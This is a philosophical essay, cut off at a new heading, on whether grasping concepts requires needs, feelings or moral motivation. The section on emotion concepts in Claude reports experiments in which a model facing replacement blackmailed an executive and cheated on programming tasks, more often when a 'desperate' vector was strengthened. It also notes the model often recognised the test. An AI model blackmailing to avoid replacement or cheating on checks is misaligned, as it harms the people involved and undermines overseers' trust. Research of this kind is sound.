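*Enactivists* hold that an organism makes its surroundings meaningful by acting to keep itself alive. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a system that produces its own parts. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson both used the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is the same molecule whether or not anything eats it, but it is *food* only for something that would break down without it. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone observes it.

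In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a gap in this account. A cell either produces itself or doesn't, and one close to death still does. So self-production alone can't explain how things could be going badly for a cell that is still alive, or why it would move before it was too late. Di Paolo added a requirement he called *adaptivity*. The organism has to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them.

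*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) applies enactivist ideas to language models and concludes that the models have purposes built into their text but no purposes of their own. It relies on an earlier analysis by Barandiaran and Almendros, which found that current systems don't qualify as autonomous agents because people have to keep them running and because the *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces, comes entirely from outside. Cuffari and colleagues think users can notice the difference. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired of it or start to worry, whereas a chatbot can keep replying in the same tone for as long as the user continues.

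An outside origin for a model's goals can't be what disqualifies it, though, because natural selection gave us thirst and the thirst is still ours. A better reason is that failure doesn't threaten the model's existence. A bacterium disintegrates if it can't find sugar, but a model's file stays intact even if its predictions are terrible.

Even so, a bacterium needs sugar but understands nothing, so enactivists need much more than needs to explain concepts. They mostly appeal to social life and language. It is also unclear why a system would have to be alive for its internal states to be about anything. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that training can give a state the function of tracking coconuts, a system can get things wrong without being able to starve. Enactivists would say that this is an error only by the trainers' standards.

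### Feeling and deciding

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio is often credited with showing that reason needs feeling. In 1994 he described patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One of them, whom he called Elliot, still scored well on intelligence tests but had wrecked his career and marriage through bad decisions. Another spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two appointment dates, then accepted the one Damasio suggested. Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings, which he called *somatic markers*, to the options we consider, and that these feelings rule out most of the bad options before we start to reason.

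Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea in 1997 with a card game. Two of the four decks paid large prizes but led to even larger losses. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before taking a card from a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it, but patients with frontal damage didn't. Later research found that players know more about the decks, and sooner, than Bechara's questions had revealed, so the feeling may follow from the knowledge.

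Either way, the patients are poor evidence that concepts depend on feeling. Three of the six in the 1997 study worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Elliot could describe a social problem, suggest several solutions and predict how each would turn out, then say he still wouldn't know what to do. These patients seem to have understood their situation but failed to act on it. They had also felt normally for decades before their injuries, so their cases can't show whether someone could acquire the same concepts without feeling.

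In AI research, Damasio has influenced theories of intelligence more than theories of meaning. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) report in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that since his 1994 book, researchers have widely accepted motivation as an essential part of intelligence. They add that even in advanced AI systems, the user or the trainer supplies the motivation.

### Signals from inside the body

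Damasio also co-wrote the proposal by Kadambi and colleagues that multimodal models need two kinds of embodiment. They argue that researchers have focused on external embodiment, by building robots and simulated environments, and have neglected internal embodiment. A version appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2026.

In humans, sensors in the organs send signals through the spinal cord and the vagus nerve to the brainstem, and from there to areas of the cortex such as the insula. These areas track the body's condition, which helps the brain correct it. Kadambi and colleagues say that such signals differ in kind from data about the outside world. What someone sees can change completely in a moment without harming them, but their core temperature has to stay within a few degrees. They explain this with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. The brain can usually revise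 a failed prediction about the outside world, but it has to hold much more firmly to the prediction that the body is at about 37°C. If the body gets colder, the brain makes that prediction come true by triggering shivering. Signals about hunger or temperature are therefore more than an extra sense, because the organism has to control its hunger and temperature to survive.

They infer that current models process words such as "hunger" and "heat" statistically, with no experience behind them. A UCLA Health press release about the *Neuron* paper, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, gives the example of a model that can describe a cup of water but can't know what thirst is like. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, says in the release that a system that faces no internal consequences has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident mistakes. The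 researchers suggest giving models persistent internal variables for things like energy, heat or uncertainty, and testing them in simulations where a model has to rest or look for food even when this interferes with its task. They also hope that such variables would make AI safer.

Kadambi and colleagues are making a proposal and report no trained system with internal embodiment. They say that nobody has yet applied internal embodiment, in the biological sense, to multimodal models. Most of the failures they cite are in recognising moving bodies or acting in simulated environments, which have more to do with external embodiment. No experiment has shown that a model with something like hunger would understand "hunger" any better.

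The idea that bodily signals are a different kind of data also has a problem. A year's record of someone's temperature is a list of numbers, and a text model could train on it. The signals are special because the body has to act on them. But a laptop also monitors its own temperature and slows down its processor before the heat can damage it, and hardly anyone thinks that overheating is bad for the laptop itself rather than for its owner. To explain why a fever is bad for the person who has it, the theory needs something beyond regulation. Enactivists would say that the body produces itself, and Damasio would emphasise that people feel what is happening to their bodies. These answers don't apply to all the same things, since a tree produces itself but probably feels nothing.

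### A digital agent with goals

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that an intelligent system needs motivation but deny that it needs a body. By motivation they mean a drive towards some states of the world and away from others. A system that only predicts symbols has no basis for ranking one above another, so the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols. They see no reason why that something should be a body. In their view, survival is simply a very difficult goal that an organism must pursue for a long time in a complicated, changing environment. They think a digital agent with a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could become intelligent in the same way.

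They imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and keeps notes for itself. A cooperative human gives it a goal, such as earning a set amount of money by a deadline, and then helps only when the agent tells them to, for example when it needs them to get past a website that blocks bots. The agent looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares what each kind of work earns and does more of the kind that pays best.

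Such an agent would be motivated in Ma and Narayanan's sense, and it might well be intelligent. But they are discussing intelligence rather than meaning, and they say an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. Someone who thinks meaning depends on needs can agree with all of this, because if the agent misses its deadline, the human is poorer but the agent has lost nothing. Ma and Narayanan even assume that computing power and energy cost practically nothing, which removes the only shortage the agent might have faced.

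Their remark about survival is partly right. People sometimes give up their lives for a child or a cause, so survival can't be the only thing that ultimately matters to them. But survival also differs from a goal like winning at chess, because a player who loses can play again, while an animal that starves can't pursue any goal. An agent that had to pay for its own computing time out of its earnings, and that permanently lost its memory when the money ran out, would be closer to the animal's position. Enactivists would still object that it doesn't produce its own parts. It is then hard to say whether they have found something essential to mattering or only a fact about how living things happen to be made.

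### Whether a reward is a stake

Reinforcement learning might seem to give a system a stake in what happens directly. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the system to increase the total reward it can expect, often with later rewards counting for less. A system trained this way behaves as if it wanted the reward.

But a reward specifies only which outcomes are better than others. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for every minute that a cup is on the table and 0 for every minute that it isn't, in a task that lasts an hour. If we subtract 10 from every reward, the robot gets −9 or −10 instead, but the behavior that scored highest before still scores highest, so the best way for the robot to behave is the same. If rewards measured how well things were going for the robot, the subtraction would have turned a good life into a miserable one without changing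 anything the robot ought to do. A thirsty animal is different, because there is a real point at which lack of water begins to damage it.

This suggests that a reward by itself is a measure of what the designers want, but it doesn't refute Ma and Narayanan, whose definition of motivation requires only a ranking. Developers typically use rewards during training. When a finished chatbot talks to a user, its parameters stay fixed and it receives no reward for a good answer. In this respect a reward is less like food than like natural selection, which shaped the appetites that people now act on. If anything in a chatbot works like an appetite, it must be among the internal states that training produced.

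### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for states of roughly this kind in one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "desperate", about a character who felt that emotion, telling it not to use the word or its synonyms. They recorded the model's internal states while it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. This left one vector per emotion, much like the difference vectors that Lepori and colleagues found for possible and impossible events.

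The vectors responded to what a situation implied as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers of the network, although the user still sounded cheerful.

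The researchers then strengthened or weakened some vectors while the model worked, which they call *steering*. In one experiment, they gave Claude pairs of activities and asked it to choose one from each. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening "hostile" made it less likely. In a second experiment, the model played an office assistant that learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model here because the final one too often recognised the test. A third experiment gave the model programming tasks it could pass only by cheating. The results below come from the office story and one of the programming tasks.

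| Change to the model | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened or "calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |

When the "calm" vector was weakened, the model wrote in capitals and interrupted itself. When the "desperate" vector was strengthened, the model cheated on the programming task but its writing stayed composed, so the vector could affect what the model did without affecting its tone.

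Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects *functional emotions* and say that they imply nothing about whether the model feels anything. The steering results matter more than the discovery of the vectors, because they show that the vectors help to determine what Claude does, including whether it commits blackmail. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story-writing method with other stories and twelve emotions, and tried to identify each story's emotion from simple word vectors, which give each word the same numbers wherever it appears. This worked for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always picking the most common emotion. Word associations can therefore do much of what looks like a grasp of emotions, so finding emotion vectors in a model is much weaker evidence of such a grasp than the steering results are.

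In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even "functional emotions" is too generous a term. They argue that an emotion does more than influence what someone says or chooses. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to run, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They don't think an emotion requires a body, since they think a frightened crowd can show the same pattern. But they infer, largely from the network's fixed structure, that Claude undergoes no such reorganisation. Their standard is reasonable, but Anthropic's experiments hardly tested it. A similar study could measure whether strengthening a model's representation of "afraid" makes it concentrate on threats and keep doing so.

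Anthropic's findings give stronger reasons for doubting that anything matters to the model. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, and the model uses the same ones for the user, for a character in a story and for itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant, although they might have missed one. A model can also look back at earlier text instead of staying in a mood. Their list of emotions includes "sleepy" and "worn out", and they say the same method would probably find a vector for hunger. Claude never sleeps or eats, so a model can have a vector for a state without being in that state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the findings as evidence about emotion concepts, not about complete artificial emotions.

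The experiments are compatible with either view of meaning. The company and the threat in the blackmail test were invented, but the concept "desperate" still guided the model's behaviour much as desperation guides a person's. People who think competence is enough for meaning will conclude that the concept works without a real stake, while those who think meaning depends on needs will conclude that the model was acting out a pattern it had learned from people who had something to lose.

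### Cups and prime numbers

The concept of a cup illustrates the argument well. A cup is for drinking, and drinking matters because animals dehydrate without it. Someone who knew the shape and weight of every cup in the world, but not that anyone ever needed to drink, would not understand what cups are for.

But one can know about a need without having it. Farmers put out blocks of salt for cattle to lick, and a farmer who has never wanted to lick one knows what they are for. A person who had taken all their food and water through a tube since birth could learn what cups are for by watching other people. So understanding "cup" doesn't seem to require feeling thirst oneself. A defender can reply that the farmer and the person with the tube have other needs, and that they understand the cow's craving or the drinker's thirst by comparison with those. That may be how people do it, but this is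 a weaker claim than the argument makes. To show that understanding itself requires having needs, the defender would have to explain why a system that knew a great deal about needs, but had none, couldn't understand what a cup is for.

"Prime number" is much harder to connect to needs. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. The definition doesn't refer to anyone's welfare, and 7 would be prime in a universe without life. Chalmers's pure thinker, which has never had any senses, could apparently prove theorems about primes without being hungry or afraid. A defender might point out that people invented counting to keep track of things they cared about, such as sheep, but how humans came to have the concept doesn't settle whether another thinker could acquire it differently.

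Haugeland's later view offers a better way to extend the argument. Suppose someone agrees that 7 × 13 = 91 but keeps saying that 91 is prime and sees no problem. We would doubt that they understood the word "prime". Haugeland would say that they don't care about getting it right, and that without such care mathematics would be just marks on paper.

This is plausible, but caring whether a proof is correct has little to do with survival, so the enactivists' and Damasio's reasons no longer apply. Much of the caring could also consist in how a system handles mistakes. A program that withdraws its claim that 91 is prime when it sees the factors, and then checks whether it has made the same mistake about 119, treats its error as an error. If the defender says that the program still doesn't care, they have to explain what caring would add to its understanding of "prime", and not just to its enthusiasm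 for the subject.

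## Whether grasping a moral concept requires being moved by it

Caring seems to matter more to grasping "wrong" than to grasping "prime", where it may add little. People use "wrong" to criticise, warn and make decisions, and someone who never used it in any of these ways might have missed its point. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, imagines a man who can't decide whether to vote on election day. Just before the polls close, a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. He is glad to have settled the question and goes home to bed. When the friend asks about voting, he replies that he knows he ought to, but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do it. Most people would find this baffling, and some would doubt that he had really accepted that he ought to vote.

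*Motivational internalists* think the doubt is justified. In their view, sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily involves some motivation to act accordingly. The motivation can be weak and other desires can outweigh it, so the view allows for people who lie while thinking it wrong. *Externalists* think the link between judgement and motivation depends on what the person wants. *Moral Motivation* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the externalist David Brink explains why moral judgements usually move people. If sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology, most people will want to do what they think is right, even though the concept "right" doesn't guarantee it.

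The dispute is also about what kind of mental state a moral judgement is. Smith, in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates three propositions from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it, other things being equal.
3. Motivation takes a desire as well as a belief, and the two are separate states.

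It is plausible that moral judgements are beliefs, that they always bring motivation with them, and that beliefs are separate from desires. But these three claims seem inconsistent, because a belief that always brought motivation with it wouldn't be separate from desire. Some philosophers reject the first claim and say that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. Externalists reject the second. If externalists are right, a person could understand "wrong" as completely as a chemist understands "acidic" and have no preference about whether an act is wrong.

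### The person who agrees and doesn't care

Externalists usually argue from the *amoralist*, someone who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. R. M. Hare answered such cases in 1952 by saying that the amoralist uses "wrong" in an *inverted-commas* sense, meaning only that other people call the act "wrong". A criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was wrong, and mean only that the court condemns it.

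Brink replied in 1989 that Hare's account doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough. An amoralist may disagree with everyone else about what is wrong, so she can't just be reporting their opinions. Lenman (*The Externalist and the Amoralist*, 1999) answers on Hare's behalf that an atheist may think he interprets scripture better than believers do, and may be right. Similarly, an amoralist could think that her neighbours misapply their own moral code. Lenman accepts that this explains only fairly small disagreements. If her verdicts differed wildly from everyone else's, and she didn't care about them either, he thinks we would no longer know what she was talking about.

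Lenman also points out that not everyone could use moral words in Hare's second-hand sense. If everyone used "good" to mean only "what other people consider good", those other people would also mean only what others consider good, and so on forever. He illustrates this with a planet called Amorality, whose universities have departments of moral science. The scientists there are much better than we are at discovering moral facts and record them carefully, but nobody on the planet has ever acted on one. Lenman finds this story preposterous and thinks that externalists can't explain why it is.

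The planet example is a real difficulty for externalists, but it shows at most that a *community* needs some people who are moved by morality. It doesn't show that everyone who understands "wrong" must be one of them. Similarly, a currency works only if most people accept it, but a shopkeeper can know exactly what a pound is worth and still refuse to take one.

Even if Hare is right that the amoralist makes no genuine moral judgements, she may still understand "wrong". Internalism concerns what it takes to *make* a moral judgement, and people can grasp a concept without making judgements of their own with it. An atheist may know what "sin" means without believing that anything is a sin. To use "wrong" in inverted commas, the amoralist has to know what other people are doing when they condemn an act, so even on Hare's account she understands a good deal about the concept.

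Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defended the possibility of an amoralist in 1999 with a story about Virginia, who has taken risks to help a stranger facing political persecution. Virginia asks Patrick to do the same for someone else, which he could do with little sacrifice. Patrick agrees that he has a moral obligation to help, but says he can't be bothered, and he never shows any sign of regret. Externalists can accept that he means what he says about his obligation. Internalists have to say either that he doesn't mean it or that he has some motivation too weak to notice.

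Svavarsdóttir uses the story to make an argument about the burden of proof, not to prove externalism. She argues that anyone who rules out an apparently sensible explanation of behaviour in advance must give a reason. Wallace (2001) accepts this, and agrees that internalists can't easily give one without assuming internalism. Robert Johnson objected that Virginia would respond to Patrick by describing the injustice again, as if he hadn't yet accepted her point, and that this shows we can't really conceive of someone like him. Svavarsdóttir (2001) doubts that most people would react this way, and suspects that many give up on people like Patrick. If Virginia did keep describing the injustice, she might only be hoping that some detail would move him.

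Wallace suggests two ways to read Patrick's case. In the first, Patrick thinks his obligation is a strong reason to help but has no motivation to, perhaps because he is depressed. He is irrational because he is failing by his own standards. In the second, which Wallace considers more natural, Patrick agrees that morality requires him to help but doesn't think its requirements give him any reason to act. Wallace doesn't think such a person is making a simple conceptual mistake. But someone who had no idea that other people treat moral requirements as reasons would be missing something, at least about how morality works in practice. It seems sensible to say that understanding "wrong" requires knowing that people treat the wrongness of an act as a reason against it, and Patrick knows that.

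Internalists have responded to such cases by weakening their thesis. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two main ways of doing so. One is *conditional* internalism, which says that the link between moral judgment and motivation holds only for people in a certain state, such as those who are psychologically normal or practically rational. This allows for people whose depression leaves them unmoved by their moral judgments, but it can make the thesis trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then it is true by definition that rational people want to do it.

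*Deferred* internalists hold that a moral judgement can lack motivation as long as it is suitably connected to others that had it. Someone might spend twenty years helping the poor, decide she has done enough, and stop feeling any pull to help, though she still thinks she ought to. It would be odd to say that she no longer understands what "ought" means. Many people are less sure that someone who has never cared about anyone understands it. The two cases differ much as a woman who goes blind at forty differs from one who has never seen. But people may be less sure only because they doubt that a person who never cared could have *learned* what "ought" means. Caring would then be needed to acquire the concept but would not be part of understanding it.

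### A blind person with a colour detector

Internalists need some reason to think that a person can use moral words correctly and still not have mastered them. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith draws a comparison with someone blind from birth who has always worn a machine that lets her feel, through her skin, how surfaces reflect light. She applies "red" and "green" as reliably as anyone who can see. Some philosophers would say she has colour concepts. Others would say she doesn't, because having them partly consists in being able to have the right visual experiences.

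Smith argues that using a word reliably doesn't prove that someone has mastered it. Those who deny that a blind person has mastered "red" already accept that she names colours correctly, so more correct answers won't change their minds. The same applies to the amoralist. An internalist can agree that she calls cruelty, theft and murder wrong, and that she picks out new examples as well as anyone else, but still maintain that she hasn't mastered the word "wrong". Smith concludes that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail.

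The comparison works up to a point. Bromwich supports it with another case, adapted from the philosopher Tyler Burge. In it, a man named Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if people sat on them. He explains away the sofas he has seen people sit on, so his theory hardly affects which things he calls sofas. Yet he denies the most basic fact about sofas, that they are for sitting on, and Bromwich concludes that he doesn't understand the concept. If so, applying a word to the right things isn't always enough for understanding it.

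But Albert has false beliefs about sofas, whereas the amoralist needn't have any about morality. She may say all the usual things about why cruelty is wrong, and mean them. Bromwich acknowledges this difference and uses Albert only to show that someone can apply a concept correctly without understanding it. That doesn't show that the amoralist is such a person. To reach Smith's conclusion, an internalist also has to claim that understanding "wrong" requires motivation in the way that understanding "red" requires visual experience. Externalists deny that claim, so the comparison begs the question at this step.

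There are reasons to doubt that grasping a moral concept requires being moved by it. Seeing red shows a person what red things look like, and blind people can know a great deal about colour without knowing that. It isn't obvious what wanting to prevent cruelty would show anyone about cruelty. Jaffro (2015) similarly argues in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* that finding an act morally required isn't a response in the sense that seeing a colour is. Feeling horror or pity might be a closer moral counterpart of seeing red. But people can feel horror at a famine and do nothing, so even if some such feeling is part of fully grasping "cruel", it doesn't follow that motivation is.

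Lenman's comparison avoids some of these problems. In it, the scientists of Amorality never eat, but they study a chemical property that happens to belong to exactly the things people on Earth find delicious. Lenman denies that they are studying deliciousness, since they have no such concept and can't know that the things are yummy. This is convincing for "delicious", which involves little besides the pleasure of eating, but "wrong" involves more. Someone can be talked out of thinking that an act was wrong by learning why the person did it, or by noticing that they would excuse a friend for the same thing. Patrick could follow such an argument and change his mind, but the scientists' chemistry includes nothing comparable.

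### What cruel acts have in common

For thick concepts such as "cruel" there is a different argument, which concerns the ability to use the word at all. One might hope to separate the description in such a concept from the evaluation. An outsider could learn the description, perhaps "causing suffering for pleasure", and leave the disapproval to others. John McDowell argued around 1980 that this may be impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls it his disentangling argument, and it goes roughly like this:

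1. The acts that people call cruel may have nothing in common that anyone could pick out without taking up the evaluative outlook from which they seem cruel.
2. To apply "cruel" to new cases, a person has to see what they have in common with the old ones.
3. So a person who stayed outside that outlook couldn't apply the word to new cases, except by luck.

The first step is plausible, because cruelty is hard to define. The type of act doesn't settle whether it is cruel, since a joke can be cruel and an amputation kind, and it may be cruel either to keep a secret from someone or to tell them. Defining cruelty as "causing suffering for pleasure" leaves out the official who turns a family away without feeling anything. Dropping "for pleasure" makes the definition too broad, because it then includes dentists who cause pain while treating patients.

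Bernard Williams, who gave thick concepts their name in 1985, argued that how people extend a concept to new cases depends on the interest it serves, and that we shouldn't assume an observer could follow them without seeing the concept's point. But Williams also thought that a perceptive observer, such as an anthropologist, could do this without coming to share the people's values, though the observer would have to take up their outlook in imagination. Many novelists who don't believe in God have done something similar by inventing a new blasphemy that outraged believers. They extended the concept of blasphemy to a case no believer had shown them, and to do so they had to understand the believers' outlook but didn't have to share it.

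This considerably weakens the argument as it applies to motivation. At most, someone who uses "cruel" competently needs to know how things look to people who care about cruelty. A bully may know this very well. He can pick the remark that will hurt a classmate most, even one nobody has made before, and he picks it because it is cruel. A defender of McDowell could answer that the bully relies on an ordinary human sensitivity to suffering and misuses it. That is probably true of most bullies, but competent use of "cruel" can still go with a motive opposite to the one internalists expect.

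Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged the first step in 2000. Children hear "cruel" applied to a limited number of acts, and then largely agree with other people about acts they have never come across. Jackson and his colleagues argued that this agreement would be a mystery if the acts had no pattern in common, so there must be one, though it may be far too complicated for anyone to write down. People can recognise a friend's face after ten years without being able to say how, and the three philosophers compared such abilities with artificial neural networks, which can learn to sort examples without anyone stating a rule.

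McDowell's defenders have another explanation of why children agree, which doesn't require a pattern in the acts themselves. They say the children share a human way of responding to suffering, and the acts resemble one another only to someone who responds in that way. But if certain features of an act, together with certain facts about human beings, lead people to find it cruel, an outsider who learned enough about both could predict which new acts they would call cruel. The outsider might need far more examples than a child does. McDowell's argument explains well why shared feelings make the word "cruel" easy to learn, but it doesn't show that nobody could learn it without them.

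### Psychopathy and moral judgement

People with psychopathy are the usual candidates for real amoralists. The psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which is used to diagnose them, covers traits such as callousness, lying and lack of remorse. When the philosopher Shaun Nichols surveyed non-philosophers, most said that psychopaths can understand what morality requires but lack the motivation to comply. Björklund and colleagues describe this as a sign that internalism doesn't match the ordinary concept of a moral judgement. The survey can't show whether psychopaths actually understand what morality requires, but several psychologists have tried to test this directly.

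Most children distinguish moral rules from conventions from an early age. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In 1995 James Blair used a task developed for children to test whether ten psychopaths and ten other patients in high-security hospitals in England made this distinction. He told them stories about both kinds of act and asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, and whether it would be all right if the teacher permitted it. Unlike the comparison group, the psychopaths didn't draw the usual distinction. They were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when they explained why an act was wrong.

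Philosophers have often cited Blair's study of psychopaths as evidence that people who don't care about others don't understand morality. But Blair had expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as a mere breach of convention, and instead they treated talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it. He suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules, which would make sense for people hoping for release. If so, their answers may reflect their situation more than their concept of wrongness.

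In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task so that prisoners couldn't make a good impression by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of sixteen acts, told them that eight were wrong only because a rule or custom forbade them and that the other eight would be wrong anyway, and asked them to say which were which. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, although IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. An internalist can object that the correct answers came from other people's ratings, so a prisoner could succeed by working out what most people think, which is what Hare's amoralist does. Even so, the result makes it harder to rely on Blair's study.

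In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser tested harder cases by giving moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. In some dilemmas a person could save several lives by harming someone with their own hands, and in others by harming someone at a distance, for example by flipping a switch. All three groups considered the hands-on harms less acceptable, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the other two groups'. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. In 2012 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found one. Their 24 psychopathic prisoners were more willing than 24 other prisoners to approve of harm at a distance, and the 12 psychopaths with low anxiety were also more willing to approve of hands-on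 harm that would save more people.

Later research suggests that such differences are small. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the results of more than twenty studies and found only weak correlations, roughly 0.1 to 0.2, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements or reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths have no grasp of moral concepts. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine had earlier argued that psychopaths' moral statements are too erratic and inconsistent to show real understanding. This may be true of some psychopaths, but it now looks too strong as a general claim.

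None of these studies refutes internalism, though. Internalists predict that someone who sincerely judges an act wrong has *some* motivation to avoid it, and the researchers didn't measure participants' motivation while they answered. A psychopath who commits a robbery may have felt a faint reluctance that greed outweighed. The studies do make it harder to argue that people who care unusually little about others must have a badly defective concept of "wrong".

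### Frontal damage in adults and in children

The philosopher Adina Roskies thought that patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the region damaged in Damasio's patient Elliot, were a clearer counterexample. In 2003, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she called such patients a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They reason about moral questions as other people do and reach similar conclusions, but often fail to act on them. They also don't sweat slightly when they look at disturbing pictures, as most people do, and Roskies took this as a sign that their motivation is missing.

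Both halves of this have drawn objections. The evidence for normal moral reasoning came largely from Elliot, who did well in an interview about dilemmas facing imaginary people, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Kennett and Fine argued that internalism concerns people's judgements about what they themselves ought to do here and now, and that these patients may not be making such judgements when they behave badly. Koenigs and colleagues had also found by 2007 that the patients' judgements aren't entirely normal. Six of them were unusually ready to approve of acts such as smothering a baby to keep soldiers from finding people in hiding.

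The evidence that motivation is missing is weaker still. Sweating indicates how aroused someone is, but a person can be calm and still want to do the right thing. In the original picture experiment, the patients did respond when they had to talk about what they saw. They also do many ordinary decent things, and Kennett and Fine concluded that they are motivated when they make moral judgements. Other critics deny that the patients have moral beliefs at all. Either claim would make the patients' behaviour compatible with internalism, but both can't be true of the same patient.

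The age of injury seems to matter. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose frontal lobes had been damaged before they were sixteen months old, one in a road accident and the other by a tumour and its removal. As adults they lied and stole without remorse, much as some patients injured later do. But unlike Elliot, they reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference in a larger, though still small, group. Patients injured in childhood were more likely than other people to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, while patients injured as adults rejected these acts as firmly as anyone else.

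This fits the idea that people need normal emotional responses to acquire moral concepts but can keep using them after those responses fade. It's the best evidence in this area that caring matters to understanding, though it supports the view that caring is needed to develop that understanding, not that it is part of it. There could also be a more ordinary explanation. A child who doesn't respond normally to punishment or to other people's distress may pay less attention to moral lessons, and early brain damage can interfere with many kinds of learning. The patients also approved of selfish acts, but they may have understood the moral objection and given it little weight.

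### Telling indifference from lack of understanding

Mistakes can help to distinguish a person who doesn't fully understand morality from one who doesn't care about it. A person who doesn't fully understand it should make mistakes that a lack of interest can't explain. They might confuse "wrong" with "against the rules", fail to see that a good excuse changes the verdict, or be lost when a case is unlike any they have met. Paying people for correct answers would help, because someone who had only been careless should improve, while someone who lacked the concept should keep making the same errors. To check for Hare's inverted-commas use of moral words, researchers could ask about practices that nearly everyone accepts and see whether the person can follow an argument that everyone is mistaken about them.

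Such tests could expose a defective concept, and perhaps would in some people with early frontal damage. They are less useful for a person who passes all of them. An internalist could still reply that Patrick is like a very good atheist interpreter of scripture. Björklund and colleagues report the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's worry that internalists and externalists will each interpret new evidence in light of the concept they already have. Even a perfect measurement of motivation wouldn't end the dispute. If it showed that Patrick had none, the externalist would call him an amoralist, and the internalist would say he wasn't making a moral judgement.

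The dispute would then be partly about what counts as a moral judgement. Jon Tresan, another philosopher whom Björklund and colleagues discuss, compares moral judgements with planets. If something must orbit a star to count as a planet, it is a necessary truth that planets orbit stars, but this isn't because of anything inside them. A planet thrown out of its orbit would no longer count as a planet, even though it was still made of the same rock and gas. Similarly, under our concept of a moral judgement, a belief might count as one only if some motivation accompanies it, in the person or in their community. Patrick's belief might then not count as a moral judgement, even though it had the same content as Virginia's and he could reason with it just as well.

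This kind of internalism could be true even if Patrick's understanding lacked nothing. Someone who claims he lacks more than a motive has to say what he gets wrong, or can't work out, because he doesn't care. He may not know what it is like to be horrified by injustice, and on Chalmers's view of "painful", that could leave him with only a partial grasp of a word like "cruel". But he would be missing a feeling, and he could have that feeling without acting on it.

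## Whether human concepts depend on human biases

McDowell's defenders say that cruel acts resemble one another only to someone who responds to suffering as humans do. Something similar may be true of non-moral concepts. Any two things are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so sorting things into kinds requires treating some features as more important than others. If human habits of attention determine which features count as important, a system without those habits might use the word "fish" correctly in every familiar case and still mean something else by it.

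### Why every learner needs a bias

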